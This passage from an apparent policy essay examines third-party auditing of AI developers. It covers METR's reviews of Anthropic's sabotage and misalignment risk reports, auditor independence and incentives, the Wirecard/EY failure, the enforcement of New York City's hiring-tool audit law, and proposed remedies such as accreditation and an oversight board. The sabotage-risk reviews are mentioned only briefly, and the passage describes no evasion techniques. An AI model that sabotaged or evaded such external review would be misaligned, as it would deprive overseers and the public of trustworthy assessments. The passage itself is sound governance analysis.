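| March 2026, sabotage | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Right of veto; METR reworded one minor point |
| May 2026, automated research | Supplementary document, survey questions, summaries of the follow-up with staff | Right of veto; no redactions |
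| October 2026, misalignment | Internal risk report only | Right of veto; no redactions |
| November 2026, automated research | Private risk report and extensive other data | Right to redact non-public information; METR could disclose this |

The veto was weaker than it sounds, at least in March and May, because Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way. People would have noticed if no review had followed. METR also published its criticisms while the veto was in force, which is some evidence that Anthropic did not use it to suppress disagreement.

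The additional access did not let the public see more of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the November review, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR shared its main conclusions freely and listed what it could not discuss, but readers had to trust its interpretation of evidence that METR said often had several plausible meanings.

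Negotiation before publication can also make a final review look milder than the first draft. An earlier version of the 2025 review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The published version listed 12, three of them significant, partly because Anthropic had made fixes. Those fixes are good for safety, but the final count understates how much was wrong at the start. In March and May 2026, METR published both its original and updated reviews, which largely solves this problem.

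### Payment, choice and shared staff

The case for trusting institutions over records depends on reviewers being both competent and independent. METR is unusually independent financially. It is funded mainly by donations, takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. However, it relies on the companies for extensive free use of their models and needs their permission to see anything confidential. METR was not paid for its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary (METR, 2026).

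An auditor that does not depend on a company for fees can still depend on it for access. None of the companies covered by METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had the right to approve its text. METR called this a meaningful improvement, but wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

Most commercial auditors have an older problem, which is that their clients pay them. Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $200,000 a year from an AI developer and expects to keep the contract for another five years. If an unfavourable report raises the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, it costs the firm an expected $400,000. If a lenient report has a 5% chance of coming to light, and the firm would then lose $3 million, its expected cost is $150,000. Few auditors would make this calculation deliberately. The pressure more often affects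 smaller choices, such as whether to ask for one more document or to call a problem "significant".

The client's choice of auditor can introduce bias even when every auditor is honest. If a developer can approach five firms and hire the one least critical of its controls, the report will be less critical than the average opinion of the five. Narrowing the audit's scope can have a similar effect because, as Desai warns, customers may mistake a few favourable findings for an endorsement of the whole system.

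Auditors are also less independent when staff move between them and the developers they audit. Someone who hopes to work for a developer may hesitate to embarrass it, and someone who used to work there may be judging former colleagues or their own past decisions. Close cooperation can have a similar effect even if no one changes jobs. METR prototyped an early approach to matching safeguards to a model's abilities, and many developers have since adopted policies built on that idea. This gives METR relevant expertise, but may also make it somewhat reluctant to conclude that the approach doesn't work.

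### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard, a German payments company, shows how an auditor with plenty of access can fail. The accounting firm EY approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade. Much of the company's reported profit came from business that partner companies supposedly handled in Asia and the Middle East. The proceeds were supposedly held in bank accounts that a trustee managed for Wirecard.

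A financial auditor normally checks a cash balance by asking the bank, and international auditing standards require the auditor to keep control of such requests so that the client can't tamper with the reply. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that EY, Wirecard's auditor, had for three years not obtained confirmation directly from a Singapore bank where Wirecard claimed to hold large sums, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard.

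Another accounting firm, KPMG, investigated in response to press allegations and reported in April 2020 that it could not establish whether the partner business was real. In June, two Philippine banks said that documents showing €1.9 billion in accounts with them were false. The sum was about a quarter of Wirecard's balance sheet. EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts. Wirecard conceded that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency within days.

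EY called the affair an elaborate fraud involving several parties around the world. Determined fraudsters can fool a careful auditor, but asking a bank directly is an ordinary precaution. In 2023, Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000, about 0.03% of the missing sum, and barred it for two years from taking on new audits for public-interest companies, such as listed firms and banks.

The Wirecard case shows that a formally independent auditor can accept a "third-party" record that the audited company helped to supply. It does not prove that fees influenced EY, because weak scepticism would explain the same mistakes. Public authorities did not do much better at first. In 2019, Germany's financial regulator temporarily banned investors from betting on a fall in Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against journalists who had reported on the company.

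### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have those tools independently audited each year for race and gender bias. Employers must also post the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The main calculation is the *impact ratio*. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 28% divided by 40%, or 0.70. A common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.80 as a possible sign of discrimination. The law requires the employer to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer can comply fully even if the audit finds a large gap.

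*Null Compliance* (2024) describes how 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants, and found 18 reports (4.6%) and 13 notices (3.3%). The 373 employers without a published audit may have had no such tool, or may have broken the law. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer could even commission an audit, dislike the result and decide that its tool was outside the law. Outsiders cannot distinguish these cases, so a missing report does not prove a violation.

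The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is supposed to enforce the law. The New York State Comptroller, an elected official who audits public bodies, examined its work between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department had reviewed 32 companies and flagged one problem, but the comptroller's team found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance among the same companies. DCI performs bias audits and would probably gain from stricter enforcement.

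DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints. The 17 instances the comptroller's team found were potential violations, not court findings. But the department had found only one at the same companies, which suggests that the main weakness was in its checking.

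### Remedies for biased or careless audits

Accreditation would set minimum qualifications for auditors and make it possible to withdraw their licences. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities, since an expert on model behaviour may know little about corporate records. Desai also wants independent checks on the quality of each assessment. Some of the people making these proposals have a stake in them, since Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which could all perform such audits. Accreditation would exclude incompetent firms, but a qualified auditor can still fail, as EY did at Wirecard.

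Changing who appoints and pays the auditor deals more directly with the incentive to be lenient. In the invented example, the $400,000 cost of honesty would mostly disappear if a public body assigned the auditor and paid it from a fund that all developers paid into. The pollution experiment in Gujarat supports this approach, although it changed several things at once. Insurers or large customers could also pay for audits, and they would at least want to know about risks they might have to cover. Donations have worked for METR, which secured commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, but legally required audits of every large developer could hardly depend on donors.

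Rotation limits how comfortable an auditor and a client can become with each other. US law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step aside after five years, and EU law generally requires such companies to change firms after ten, with some extensions. KPMG could not verify in months what EY had accepted for years, but this may not support rotation, because KPMG was investigating specific allegations. An ordinary new auditor might have accepted the same documents. A new firm also needs time to understand the client, which is a considerable drawback when the client's systems change every few months.

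The most ambitious proposal is a body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created the board in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It registers the firms that audit listed companies, inspects samples of their work and can fine them or revoke their registration. Fees from listed companies and brokers fund it, so the audit firms do not choose or pay their inspectors. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit version for AI, whose standards would need final government approval.

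In the invented example, if an overseer's inspections raised the chance of exposing a lenient report from 5% to 15%, the expected cost of leniency would rise to $450,000, slightly more than the cost of honesty. Real inspections do find problems. PCAOB staff estimated that in 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023, the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion in at least one area. Inspectors deliberately pick many audits that look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Even so, two decades of oversight have not made careful auditing routine. Germany also had an audit regulator, but EY still approved Wirecard's accounts.

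### Cost, scarce expertise and box-ticking

Brundage and colleagues estimate that even a limited audit costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. OpenAI or Google could easily afford this, but a small company might have to choose between the audit and another engineer. Desai warns that a process too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps across the market. Basing requirements on how dangerous a model is would help, though small companies can also build dangerous models.

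Scarce expertise is a harder problem. As with the European Commission's outside experts, strict independence rules leave fewer people who may do the work. Suppose only four firms can properly audit a frontier model. If one advises the developer, another has recently hired the developer's head of safety and a third has just finished its permitted term, only one firm is left and the rotation rule has achieved little. Bias audits in New York are much simpler, yet in one count three firms produced more than half of the published reports. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or hire subcontractors to cover missing skills, which would make better use of existing experts but not increase their number.

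Standard requirements make audits easier to compare but also easier to satisfy without thinking. A New York auditor can calculate every impact ratio correctly without asking whether the tool measures anything relevant to the job. METR's reviews are far less standardised. They follow one company's argument claim by claim, and a checklist would probably not have included whether "below 50%" was low enough. But that kind of judgement is hard to standardise, and two capable reviewers might reasonably disagree.

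An overseer could allow auditors this freedom if it regularly repeated part of their work. It could give a second team the same evidence, or test auditors on planted faults, as Zhao and colleagues suggest. The comptroller in New York did a modest version of this, and rechecking just 32 companies was enough to show how much the city's own reviewers had missed.
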